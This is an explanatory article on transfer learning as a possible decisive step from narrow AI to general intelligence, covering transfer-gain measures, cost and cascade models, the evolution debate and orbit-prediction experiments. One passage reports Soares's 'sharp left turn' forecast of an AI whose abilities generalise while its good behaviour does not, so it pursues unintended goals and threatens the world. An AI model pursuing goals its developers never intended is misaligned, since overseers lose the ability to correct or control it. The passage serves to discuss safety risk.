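# Transfer milestones on the path from narrow AI to general intelligence and superintelligence

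## What is a transfer milestone?

In artificial intelligence (AI), transfer occurs when what a system learned in one domain makes it perform better or faster in another. A transfer milestone is the first time a system reliably transfers across a gap that earlier systems could not. Some researchers hold that the step from narrow AI to general AI depends on transfer, and some versions of the argument extend to superintelligence. Physics supplies the clearest test cases because an experimenter can write down the law that governs a simulated world, change one thing in that world, and check which of a model's predictions are still correct.

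### Narrow AI, AGI and ASI

Narrow AI is competent only in the tasks or domain its developers built or trained it for. Two examples are AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Each outperforms people at its one job but cannot do the other's, and AlphaGo cannot play draughts, another board game.

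Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system with roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. Such a system could draft a letter to a landlord, work out a household budget, follow the plot of a film and pick up an unfamiliar card game, each about as well as a typical adult. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in the same way, and adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because current models are. Stricter definitions require a system to match or surpass people on nearly every cognitive task.

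Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system more capable than large organisations of human experts in nearly all domains. As an illustration, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. Finding new medicines faster than the whole pharmaceutical industry would not be enough to qualify a system as an ASI, because it would also have to outperform the corresponding institutions in engineering, law, economics and nearly every other field.

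### Transfer and training

Transfer, in the ordinary, positive sense, means that training in one domain helps in another. A violinist learns the viola in months instead of years because the fingering and bowing carry over. In negative transfer, earlier training makes performance in a new domain worse. A squash player on a tennis court may at first do worse than someone who has never held a racket, because the habitual flick of the wrist sends the ball over the fence. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of videos of objects falling on Earth may predict falls that are too fast on a simulated Moon.

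In negative transfer, earlier learning damages a later skill. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, a well-known weakness of neural networks in which training on a new task overwrites what the network had learned for an old one.

Developers train most current systems in two stages. Pretraining is broad training on varied data, and fine-tuning is shorter, later training on data for a particular task. For example, a hospital might take a language model pretrained on billions of web pages and fine-tune it on ten thousand discharge letters, so that it drafts new letters in the hospital's style. A model whose pretraining is broad enough for people to adapt it to many such tasks is called a foundation model. Pretraining is worth paying for only if what the model learns transfers to the later task, making fine-tuning cheaper or its result better.

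A zero-shot test skips the second stage, so the model faces a new task or setting without training on any examples from it. For example, a shop might ask a language model to sort complaints by urgency when the model has never trained on complaints sorted that way.

Data are out of distribution when they differ from the model's training data in a way that matters for the task. For a program that learned to recognize road signs from summer photographs, a sign half covered in snow is out of distribution. A clean sign in a town missing from the photographs is also new, but the difference hardly matters if the town uses standard signs. A zero-shot test need not include out-of-distribution data. The complaints are in ordinary English, and the model was trained on a great deal of it, so success with them is weak evidence that the model would handle out-of-distribution data well.

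### A measure of transfer

A simple measure compares two models on one target task. The first starts from scratch, while the second has had earlier training in another domain. Both then receive the same training on the target task. If E₀ is the error of the model without prior training and E₁ the error of the model with it, then

transfer gain = (E₀ − E₁) / E₀

Suppose a model trained from scratch to predict where a thrown ball will land misses by 20 cm on average. A second model, pretrained on videos of sliding and colliding blocks, misses by 12 cm. Its gain is (20 − 12) / 20 = 0.4, so pretraining removed 40% of the error. A third model, pretrained on cartoons in which characters run off cliffs and hang in the air before they drop, misses by 25 cm. Its gain is (20 − 25) / 20 = −0.25, which is negative transfer because the error is 25% larger than with no pretraining.

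The gain is at most 1, when prior training removes all the error, but it has no lower limit. For example, a model whose error triples has a gain of −2.

Transfer gain also depends on how much target data the two models receive. With 100 recorded throws, the errors might be 20 cm and 12 cm, as above. With 10,000 throws, the model that started from scratch has mostly caught up. The errors might then be 5.0 cm and 4.8 cm, which reduces the gain to 0.04 even though the pretraining is the same. A transfer gain therefore means little without the amount of target data. To measure learning speed, an experimenter can use numbers of examples in the formula instead of errors. If the model that started from scratch needs 1,000 throws to reach a given accuracy and the pretrained model needs 250, the saving is 0.75.

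A large gain can still leave performance poor. If pretraining cuts a robot's failure rate from 90% to 60%, the gain is one third, but the robot still fails more often than not. This is why the definition of a milestone includes the word "reliable". A demonstration has to show both that earlier learning helped and that the result is good enough to depend on.

The "because" in the definition of transfer is harder to establish. The pretrained model has had more training in total, and part of its advantage may come from that alone. A careful experiment therefore includes a control model with an equal amount of pretraining on irrelevant material. The target task may also have been in the pretraining data, so a model trained on practically everything may look general without having transferred anything. This is often difficult to rule out for models trained on a large part of the internet, which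 is one reason to prefer experiments in invented physical worlds.

### Where the idea comes from

In a short talk (undated transcript, *Transfer learning is key to AGI*), Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, described transfer as using knowledge from one domain in a totally new one. He called it "the key to actually general intelligence". He said he had played so many board games that if someone taught him a new one, he would immediately apply heuristics, or rules of thumb, from the games he knew. No machine could do the same at the time of the talk, he said.

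He also said he expected the answer to lie in conceptual knowledge "abstracted away from the perceptual details of where you learned it from". In chess, the carved horse's head and the black and white squares are perceptual details. Threatening two things at once, so that the opponent can save only one, is a concept that also works in draughts, in some card games and arguably in wage negotiations. A learner that ties this concept to the look of the chess pieces can't use it in another game.

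In *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Neuron* on 19 July 2017, Hassabis et al. observed that a person who can drive a car, use a laptop or chair a committee meeting can usually act effectively when faced with an unfamiliar vehicle, operating system or social situation. Two weeks later, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) repeated the example for a general audience in *AI and Neuroscience* and called transfer a key challenge for AI research. ChessBase's *DeepMind founder motivates children*, a report on a school chess event, quotes Hassabis crediting chess with helping him develop "the transfer of learning from one domain to another", though this is his personal account and not a measured effect.

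The *Neuron* review described two early results that illustrate the idea in machines. In one, a network learned from images to represent an object's position, rotation and size separately, with different internal units for each. Because the unit for position did not depend on shape, the network could handle the position of an object whose shape was new to it. This is a very small example of a concept separated from the details in which it was learned. The other result used a progressive network, which keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from its first task fixed, adds a new set for the second task, and lets the new part use the features that the old part computes. Progressive networks used knowledge from one video game to learn another quickly. They also transferred skill from a simulated robot arm to a real one, which greatly reduced the training time on the real arm.

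These results show that "no machine can do that" is too strong if it covers every kind of transfer, but they don't refute it for the case Hassabis had in mind, a player who brings a lifetime of assorted games to one that is entirely new. His account of the mechanism was a conjecture. Hassabis et al. wrote that nobody knew how humans or other animals achieve high-level transfer, and that direct evidence was lacking for brain codes that represent abstract relations independently of particular objects. They did report a suggestive neuroimaging experiment. The brain has cells that map physical space in a hexagonal grid, and the experiment found signs of a similar code in people sorting abstract categories, though they thought much more work would have to back this up.

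In a later interview with CMSWire, Hassabis emphasized learning, saying "When we say general, we mean general learning". His test was whether a system can learn new knowledge in any domain. This is close to the earlier claim but not the same, because a system could in principle pass by learning every domain from scratch, slowly and inefficiently. Transfer also requires that learning nine domains make the tenth easier to learn.

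### Five gaps

Transfer from tennis to table tennis covers a much shorter distance than transfer from tennis to tax law. Psychologists call transfer between domains with little in common "far transfer", but there is no agreed unit for measuring the distance. The following five gaps help organize the discussion.

1. New cases under one law. A model has trained on balls thrown at up to 4 metres per second and must predict a throw at 8. Nothing about the world has changed except a number. Yet this can defeat a learner that has only fitted its examples. At an angle of 45 degrees and without air resistance, the distance a ball travels over level ground is the square of its speed divided by the strength of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A ball thrown at 3 metres per second lands after 0.9 m, one at 4 after 1.6 m, and one at 8 after 6.5 m. A learner that draws a straight line through the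 first two cases and extends it arrives at about 4.5 m, two metres short.

2. Other physical systems. The equations now change, though some of their structure survives. A drop of ink spreads through still water in much the same way as heat spreads through a metal plate, and a model of the one might give a head start on the other.

3. Other worlds and bodies. Here a system has to act as well as predict. It may move from one game to another with different rules, or from a robot arm with two fingers to a hand with five. The progressive network's step from the simulated arm to the real one belongs here.

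4. Other fields and new theories. A system might use habits of proof from mathematics in chemistry, or find a theory that its training data do not contain. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test" of the second ability, in which a system with only the physics of the years before general relativity would have to discover that theory.

5. AI research itself. A system would apply what it had learned in mathematics, programming and experimental science to the design of better AI systems. The skills are much the same as in any other research. The difference is in the product, which may be a successor that is better at transfer.

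The order is an aid to explanation, not an established scale, and no experiment has shown that the later gaps are wider than the earlier ones. Difficulty also varies widely within each gap. Going from 4 metres per second to 5 is easier than going from 4 to 400, where air resistance dominates. Systems don't have to cross the gaps in this order either. A language model might do useful work on the code that trains other models while a video model gets the flight of a ball wrong. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that the ability profiles of real systems may be jagged compared with people's. Success at AI research therefore wouldn't prove that a system had mastered new cases under one law, and a system that failed with thrown balls might still cross some of the later gaps.

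### Three meanings of "decisive"

People who call some form of transfer decisive may mean that it is necessary, so that later abilities can't develop without it. They may mean that it is sufficient, so that a system that has it needs little further work to gain the later abilities. Or they may mean that it is sharp, so that the ability goes from nearly absent to reliable over a short span of scale, data or time.

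Everyday skills can have some of these properties without the others. Reading is necessary for a career in law but far from sufficient, and it is not sharp, because most children learn it over several years. Learning to balance on a bicycle is sharp, since it often happens in a single afternoon after days of falling off, but very little else depends on it.

The same distinction applies to machines, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence. To show that transfer is necessary for general intelligence, one must rule out coverage, in which a company trains one model on so many tasks that hardly anything new remains. If that worked, transfer would not be necessary, even if it took fewer resources. A claim of sufficiency needs a record of how much additional data, engineering and human effort the next ability took after a system crossed a gap. A claim of sharpness needs measurements of transfer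 gain at many model sizes or amounts of data, because two measurements, one low and one high, cannot show whether the gain rose abruptly or gradually.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A sudden jump in a model's grasp of collisions would support sharpness, but it would not show whether anything important follows from the jump. If every model without transfer failed at some scientific task, that would support necessity, but it could not show that models with transfer would succeed at anything else.

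Hassabis's word "key" could have either of the first two meanings, since a key is both something one needs and something that opens the door. The rest of his talk suggests that he meant necessity. He ended by calling transfer one of the big challenges on the way to general AI, which implies that there are others. The *Neuron* review discusses several, including learning from few examples, planning, and learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. Hassabis did not predict in the talk how suddenly transfer would come.

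## Why might one kind of transfer be the decisive step?

The argument for a decisive transfer milestone is about how much training each new domain requires. Narrow AI has to learn every domain from scratch. Nothing AlphaGo learned about Go made it easier for AlphaFold to predict protein structures. If a system could reuse most of what it had learned, each further domain would take less training, and at some point the remaining ones might take almost none. The argument has four premises.

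1. Shared structure. Domains that look different often follow the same patterns. A weight that bobs on a spring and the current in a simple radio circuit obey the same equation, with the circuit's inductance in the place of the weight's mass.
2. Abstraction. A system can represent such a pattern separately from the domain in which it learned it. It then has a rule about anything that resists change and has a force pulling it back, with or without springs.
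3. Cheap learning. With enough of these patterns, a system can learn a new domain at a small fraction of the usual cost, because it has to learn only what is peculiar to that domain.
4. Generality. A system that can cheaply master one domain after another will soon have mastered most of them, which amounts to general intelligence.

If all four are true, the first system that reliably forms and reuses abstract patterns already has most of what general intelligence requires. That would make transfer sufficient for AGI, or nearly so, but it would not show that transfer is necessary or that it arrives suddenly.

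Some of the premises are more secure than others. Shared structure is easy to find, but the argument requires it to make up a large part of what there is to learn. Chess and tax law are both systems of rules, for example, but noticing this probably helps a chess player very little with a tax return. Whether a system abstracts the shared structure depends on the system, and experiments can test it. The generality premise is the safest if AGI means roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, because the median adult has mastered very few sciences. The argument depends mostly on how efficiently the system can learn.

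### Why physics is the favoured example

In physics, the shared structure is large and exact. An apple near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate toward the Earth at 9.8 / 60², or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. Astronomers get the same value from the size and period of the Moon's orbit. Someone who has learned the law from apples needs only one new number, the Moon's distance, to calculate its acceleration.

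The astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, also uses the apple and the planets to show how one small set of equations can link two kinds of observation that look nothing alike. Ho founded Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that builds large models for science. She objects that AI for science has developed as separate systems, each with deep knowledge of one field. She proposes a single foundation model for all the natural sciences, trained on telescope images, sensor readings, medical scans and simulation output. Her proposal relies on what she calls the polymathic hypothesis, that knowledge from other disciplines makes a model better at specialized tasks.

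She would begin with fluid dynamics and astrophysics because they share symmetries and conservation laws. A symmetry here is a change that leaves the law unchanged, such as moving the whole experiment three metres to the left. Under a conservation law, a total such as energy or mass stays constant while its parts vary. A model of ocean currents has to learn that water flowing into a region either flows out again or piles up there. If it learns this as a fact about flow in general, it doesn't have to learn it again for gas in a galaxy.

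Engineers can also build such laws into a model by hand. This gives it an inductive bias, a tendency to adopt one kind of rule when several fit the data. Ho thinks building in the laws may be unnecessary, since recent large training runs suggest that a model with enough data can learn them itself.

Researchers can also check a model of physics against a known law, which nobody can do for a model of office politics.

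The direct test of the polymathic hypothesis compares a model pretrained on domain A with one trained only on the target, domain B, using the same total compute for each. The test is demanding because pretraining on A has to help more than spending the same compute on B. According to Ho, small tests and some medium-sized ones in fluid dynamics have found that pretraining on biological fluids or ocean simulations improves performance in other contexts, such as aerodynamics and astrophysics. She adds that the tests are expensive and often compare only two options, and that the field still has no rigorous measure of how much knowledge transfers between disciplines.

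Ho's plan also gives priority to domains that matter to science and society and are likely to help the ones already in the collection. This is a sensible way to build a useful model, but it favors domains where transfer is likely, so the results could overstate how far transfer reaches. For example, ocean currents and the air over a wing are closely related. Physicists have also spent four centuries looking for laws that hold everywhere and keeping the ones that do. Success in physics would show that abstraction and reuse are possible where the shared structure is strong, but not how much structure physics shares with contract law or child care.

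Ho uses "AGI" to mean the level of a talented undergraduate who does many things well, though not perfectly, and learns new things quickly. Because this definition includes fast learning, the step from efficient learning to general intelligence is almost automatic. She does not predict a sudden jump. Her plan depends on years of data collection, first by small groups of experts, then by wider collaborations and finally by automated systems, and she expects the resulting model to assist scientists without replacing them.

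### What 100 domains would cost

A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of transfer. The numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose there are 100 domains. The first costs C to master, and each of the other 99 costs (1 − t)C, where t is the share of the cost that transfer saves. The total is

C + 99(1 − t)C

| t | Cost of all 100 domains | Domains that a budget of 10C would buy |
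|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100C | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50.5C | 19 |
| 0.9 | 10.9C | 91 |
| 0.99 | 1.99C | 901 |

At t = 0.5, a general system costs about half as much as it would with no transfer, which helps but changes little. At t = 0.99, the last 99 domains together cost slightly less than the first. Strong transfer might be decisive because a developer that has paid for one domain can then afford practically all of them.

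The result depends heavily on t being the same in every domain. Suppose that 10 of the 99 later domains do not benefit from transfer at all, while the other 89 still have t = 0.99. The first domain costs C, the ten exceptions cost 10C and the remaining 89 cost 0.89C, for a total of 11.89C. This is about six times the earlier figure, and the exceptions account for 84% of it. A laboratory that raised t from 0.99 to 0.999 in the 89 easy domains would save only 0.8C. If it got five of the ten exceptions to transfer as well as the others, it would save 4.95C.

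Domains where feedback is slow or scarce are likely exceptions. A system that knows a lot of chemistry still has to wait five years for the results of a five-year drug trial. Abstraction also helps little in domains full of arbitrary facts, such as irregular verbs or the parking rules of a particular town, although a system can often look such facts up.

The first domain may also cost more than C. Patterns general enough to reuse everywhere might come only from long and varied pretraining. If that pretraining costs 50C, the total at t = 0.99 is 50.99C, slightly more than the total at t = 0.5 with an ordinary first domain. Strong transfer would still lower costs for later developers who could use the pretrained model, but the first developer would have saved nothing compared with the t = 0.5 case.

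This model has no threshold. Each increase of 0.01 in t saves 0.99C, whether t goes from 0.10 to 0.11 or from 0.98 to 0.99. The steepness appears only in the last column of the table, where the number of domains a fixed budget covers rises faster and faster as t approaches 1.

### A forecast of sudden mastery

Some researchers expect a threshold. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares forecast that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes very far beyond its training data and masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough that it "more-or-less singlehandedly threatens the entire world". Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thought the system would probably need no specific training for its most skilled feats. He noted that people reached the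 Moon without many generations of natural selection for skill at rocket engineering.

He called this moment a "sharp left turn". His main concern was that the system's good behaviour would not generalize along with its abilities, so it would pursue goals its developers never intended. He distinguished the turn from self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, because humans outstripped other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains.

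Physics, bioengineering and psychology have little subject matter in common, but Soares thinks they share methods of thought. In his view, many training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons rest on a simple logical core, much as the same arithmetic applies to anything one can count. He compares good thinking to an attractor well. A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and in the same way systems with very different training would converge on the same general skills.

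This makes the premise of shared structure much broader than a list of physical laws could. Looking for observations that would disprove one's own ideas is useful to a physicist, a geneticist and a therapist. But the broader version is also harder to test, because no equation defines good thinking. Much of the work in any science also depends on specific knowledge, so someone who thinks clearly but knows no chemistry is still a poor chemist.

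Soares acknowledged that he was "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it", and he gave no date or measurable threshold for his forecast. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. He said AI systems that passed certain levels of ability with no sharp turn might also do so, though he expected to recognize those levels only when he saw them. He also conceded that sceptics would probably remain unconvinced until too late, because most of the advance evidence he expected was already in. A forecast like this can be right, but experiments in the next few years can do little to confirm or refute it.

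### Is generality all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis (2023) gives a reason to expect a threshold in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, "with nothing in-between".

The main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A machine that falls just short can't do this however fast it runs, but a few simple operations are enough to make a machine Turing-complete. Ruthenis thinks human understanding has crossed a similar threshold. People can form a concept of anything that mathematics can describe, and they can bundle many parts into a new concept with rules of its own, as when they treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a crowd of traders as a market.

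On this account, the structure of the world makes such an ability both possible and necessary. A mind is a small part of the world, so it cannot hold all of it in detail. Short summaries work because the world "abstracts well", so a person can, for example, catch a ball without tracking its atoms. But the rules of cells differ from those of molecules or governments, and nobody knows in advance what the next level of description will look like. A thinker with a fixed set of concepts will eventually meet a level that none of them fits, so it needs a way to make new ones. Ruthenis later clarified that a universally capable system needs a mechanism that can build a model of any new environment and an algorithm that can use any such model.

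To support the claim that people meet the standard, Ruthenis points out in *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* that they do not keep running into processes they fundamentally cannot understand. This is weak evidence, because people might not notice what they can't conceive, just as a chimpanzee has presumably never noticed that it doesn't understand inflation.

The analogy also leaves out how much time and computation a task takes. Given enough memory and time, a home computer from 1980 is as universal as a modern data centre, but it would be too slow to produce a useful weather forecast. Universality determines what a system can do in principle, while the argument for a decisive step requires that the system can learn new domains quickly and with little computation. A system could suddenly become universal and still need a thousand years of computing to learn organic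 chemistry. So even if universality is binary, useful ability may still rise gradually as the system gains memory, speed and better concepts.

Ruthenis partly agrees that a system may not be able to use its generality fully at first. The new component might start with little computing power, and older habits might often override it, much as early humans with modern-sized brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years. But Ruthenis expects this period of weakness to be short or easy to miss. Language models already have large resources and very broad knowledge, so a general component that formed inside one could become powerful within a few steps of a single training run.

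Language models are also the hard case for the binary view, because it is difficult to tell from outside which side of the line they are on. In Ruthenis's example, a model is told that a nonsense word equals −1 and correctly adds 3 to it. The word is new to the model, but the model may simply have filled a blank in a template for arithmetic. Ruthenis suspected that the models of 2023 did everything this way, using templates at many levels of abstraction, and could not make new ones. In state-of-the-art models, the templates would cover nearly every concept that people have. If such a system behaves almost exactly like a general one, the line matters less in practice than the theory implies. But if the difference becomes large when a task requires a concept that nobody has had before, tests of transfer should concentrate on such tasks.

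### How a gradual improvement could start a cascade

A threshold can also arise with no binary ingredient. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that each domain a system masters enables it to master R others on average, and that each of those enables R more. Starting from one domain, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

for any R below 1. This comes to 2 domains at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Above 1 the sum has no limit, and growth can continue until no domains are left.

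Suppose better training methods raise R by 0.05 a year, starting at 0.5. After six years R is 0.8, and the expected total has risen from 2 domains to 5. Three years later R is 0.95 and the total is 20. One year after that R reaches 1, and the formula no longer gives a finite answer. R has risen at a constant rate throughout, but someone who counted only the mastered domains would see little growth for most of the decade and then a very rapid increase.

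The arithmetic is the same as in a nuclear reactor. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes the one that physicists built from graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The neutron multiplication factor is the average number of new splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if this factor is even slightly below 1 and grows if it is slightly above.

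Domains of knowledge, unlike uranium atoms, are not all alike or close together. If the 100 domains fall into ten groups of ten with no links between the groups, a cascade that starts in one group stops after ten domains, however high R is within that group. A system might learn all of physics this way without learning any psychology. Unconnected groups are as much of a problem here as the exceptions are in the cost model.

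The formula also overstates the total near R = 1 when there are only 100 domains, because the later ones will often unlock domains that the system has already mastered. The system will probably master the easy domains first, so R may fall over time. Unlocking is also usually partial. Knowledge of physics might take a system 60% of the way to mastering chemistry, and the last 40% might need new data.

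An R above 1 does not guarantee an explosion either. If the number of domains that each one unlocks follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1, about 82% of cascades that start from a single domain still die out. Those that survive may be slow. The expected total takes 25 rounds to pass 100 domains at R = 1.1, compared with six at R = 2. If each round takes a year of experiments, the slower cascade needs 25 years to reach that point.

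Nobody knows the value of R for any AI system, or whether a single number could describe it. The maps that Ho proposes would come closest to measuring R. They would show how much training in each scientific field helps a model in every other field, revealing both strong links and isolated groups. Until researchers have these maps, the cascade model shows only that a gradual change can produce a sudden result.

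### The human precedent

Humans are the only species known to have general intelligence, so much of the dispute is about how they got it. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. He writes that brains evolved with "literally zero selection pressure" to solve problems in either field, yet the abilities they evolved for other purposes turned out to work on millions of new tasks. He adds that the sciences together are worth much more than the sum of their separate values.

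The human brain is hard to dispute as proof that wide transfer is possible, because it developed for one set of problems and can solve very different ones. It is much weaker evidence that transfer makes learning quick. An astrophysicist needs some twenty years of education. One who retrains as a biologist can skip the statistics and programming but still needs years of study, so the t between two sciences in one person is far below 0.99. Humanity covers its many domains mainly by having different people specialize in them.

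The claim of suddenness is more contested. Soares argues that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* sharply changed several trends. With machines, people far exceed all other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. In *New report*, Yudkowsky interprets brain growth in human ancestors as evidence that each addition to the brain brought increasing benefits for survival and reproduction, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. Soares anticipated the replies that natural selection is an unintelligent designer, that humans were perhaps not so far above the trend, and that the real advance was culture, but he chose not to answer them there.

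*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) develops the reply about culture. Most animals learn all their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Only their genes carry information forward, and genes change slowly. Once people could pass on some of their knowledge by teaching and example, knowledge began to accumulate at the speed of learning rather than the speed of genetic change.

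Pope roughly estimates the difference. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. These numbers are guesses, and they treat one brain update as equal to one step of evolution, though Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more. The conclusion would hold even if the guesses were far off, since culture would still advance about 1,200 times as fast if it preserved only one part in a million.

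Pope argues that AI developers have no such reserve to release, because they do not discard the results of billions of learning steps for every step they keep. He attributes the breadth of human abilities to "training data" that people widened over many generations, largely through science, rather than to a small change in the brain. On this view, the human case gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to broaden suddenly unless its data broaden too. Pope did think that rapid progress could come in other ways, such as through AI systems that do AI research.

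If this is right, it weakens the argument from evolution at its most important point. Humans have had the same kind of brain for some 300,000 years, but its capacity for transfer produced no physics for nearly all of that time, and astrophysics appeared only in the last few hundred years. The long delay fits the binary view too, though, since Ruthenis also allows a system time to grow into its generality.

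In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the sudden jump in human civilization must count at least somewhat as evidence against gradual AI progress, because people would have taken slow growth over millions of years as evidence for it. He added that if teaching and better training material helped humans become general, as Pope held, AI systems could become general by the same means. Pope replied that the jump is evidence for a general tendency toward jumps only if it would have been unlikely without one, and he argued that culture made it nearly certain.

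Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that learning systems in general tend to make sudden leaps in ability. Suppose also that this tendency would have made the human leap certain. If the leap would otherwise have had only a 1% chance, its occurrence raises the 30% to 98%. If culture alone would have given it a 50% chance, the 30% rises to 46%. If culture would have given it a 90% chance, the 30% rises only to 32%, and if culture made it certain, the 30% doesn't change. Mowshowitz is therefore right that the human leap is some evidence for the general tendency unless culture made the leap certain, but the evidence is weak if Pope is even roughly right about culture.

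Biologists have not settled whether he is right about culture. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn, for example when the young imitate their parents. If animals were doing this long before humans appeared, something else has to explain why only humans passed on so much. Symbolic language is an obvious candidate, though a change in the brain may have had to come first. It is also possible that earlier species passed on just enough for each generation to relearn what its parents knew, so knowledge did not accumulate. In the twentieth century, several psychologists raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none of the animals came close to learning physics. A child who grows up without language or teaching will not learn it either. Human science seems to have needed both a certain kind of brain and a culture, which makes it difficult to credit the leap to one of them.

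Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, partly agrees with each side. Like Pope, he thinks the evolution of a species is a poor model for training an AI, and he prefers to compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime. But he thinks Pope's account covers only how ideas are produced and transmitted. Progress also depends on selecting the good ideas and building on them without end. Mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, even though they received no new data, because they can judge which of their own ideas make sense.

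Mowshowitz also thought this point important. In 2023 Byrnes had observed that language models could not learn by themselves as people do, or as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In early 2025 Byrnes still found that the available models did not have the full cycle of production, selection and accumulation to any significant degree. They could judge an idea within a conversation, but the judgement did not permanently improve what they knew. He expected a later kind of AI to complete the cycle in every domain at once, since human judgement also works in any domain.

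Byrnes's view on timing is closer to Soares's than to Pope's. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI to emerge suddenly into an unprepared world, though elsewhere he has guessed that the change will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. He thinks the decisive ability is for a system to work out something it doesn't yet know how to do, in fields where nothing outside the system checks its answers. Software can check a formal proof or recognize checkmate, but nothing comparable exists for legal reasoning or military strategy. A system that learns quickly only with such checks could therefore master mathematics and still make slow progress in those fields.

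## Does a model that predicts motion learn a law it can reuse?

The argument for a decisive milestone assumes that a system can store a pattern separately from the setting where it learned the pattern. Planetary motion is a simple test case, because astronomers could predict orbits before they knew the law behind them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' future positions very accurately, but they did not explain why planets stay on them and were little help with other questions about motion.

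Isaac Newton later found the law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses and many other results follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion. Suppose a planet circles a distant star at the Earth's distance from the Sun but takes half a year. It must accelerate toward its star four times as strongly as the Earth does toward the Sun, so the star must have four times the Sun's mass. An ellipse drawn through the planet's past positions predicts the same path but doesn't give the star's mass. The law also gives the pull on the planet at every point of its path.

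A model that had learned this law from orbits should need very few examples to predict a related quantity, such as force.

### The orbit experiments

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had one star, of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and up to ten planets. The simulation left out the pull between planets, which is tiny. It recorded positions every week in half the systems and every six months in the rest. The researchers cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, the unit of text that a language model processes. The dataset contained 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next token. The model had 109 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

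On solar systems outside the training data, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that just repeats the planet's last position. At 100 steps, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe to find out what the transformer had learned. The probe tests how a learner extends a few examples to new cases, because this reveals which rules it favours. It has four steps.

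1. Choose the state, meaning the facts that determine the future according to the theory. In Newtonian mechanics these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and calculate it for 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on those examples, and have it predict the quantity for other orbits.
4. Repeat this for 100 invented quantities, and compare the predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

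The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different Newtonian states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. If it had relied on the Newtonian state, it would have given similar answers for two orbits whenever the oracle did.

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict force. For the Sun's eight planets, they supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded positions, and the predictions for the rest were poor. They then used 10,000 simulated systems with one planet each and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the transformer's predictions produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. The data were good enough to recover Newton's law, because the same program found it all five times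 from the predictions of a very simple method that looked up the two most similar known states.

Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no rule. The strange formulas therefore show that the transformer's predictions did not obey Newton's law, but not that it had five laws of its own. Vafa and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that the transformer learned rules of thumb that work for particular tasks. The transformer also failed in an easier version of the experiment, with only two bodies of similar mass in each system. There, symbolic regression found F ∝ m₁/eʳ, a force that weakens with distance, as in Newton's law, but at the wrong rate.

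### Transfer without the law

The same researchers tested models of Othello, a board game in which players place and flip black and white pieces. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's top predicted next move was legal 99.9% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned such a model to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places. The legal moves on its incorrect board still frequently matched those on the real one, so the model had kept enough information about the board to choose a legal move.

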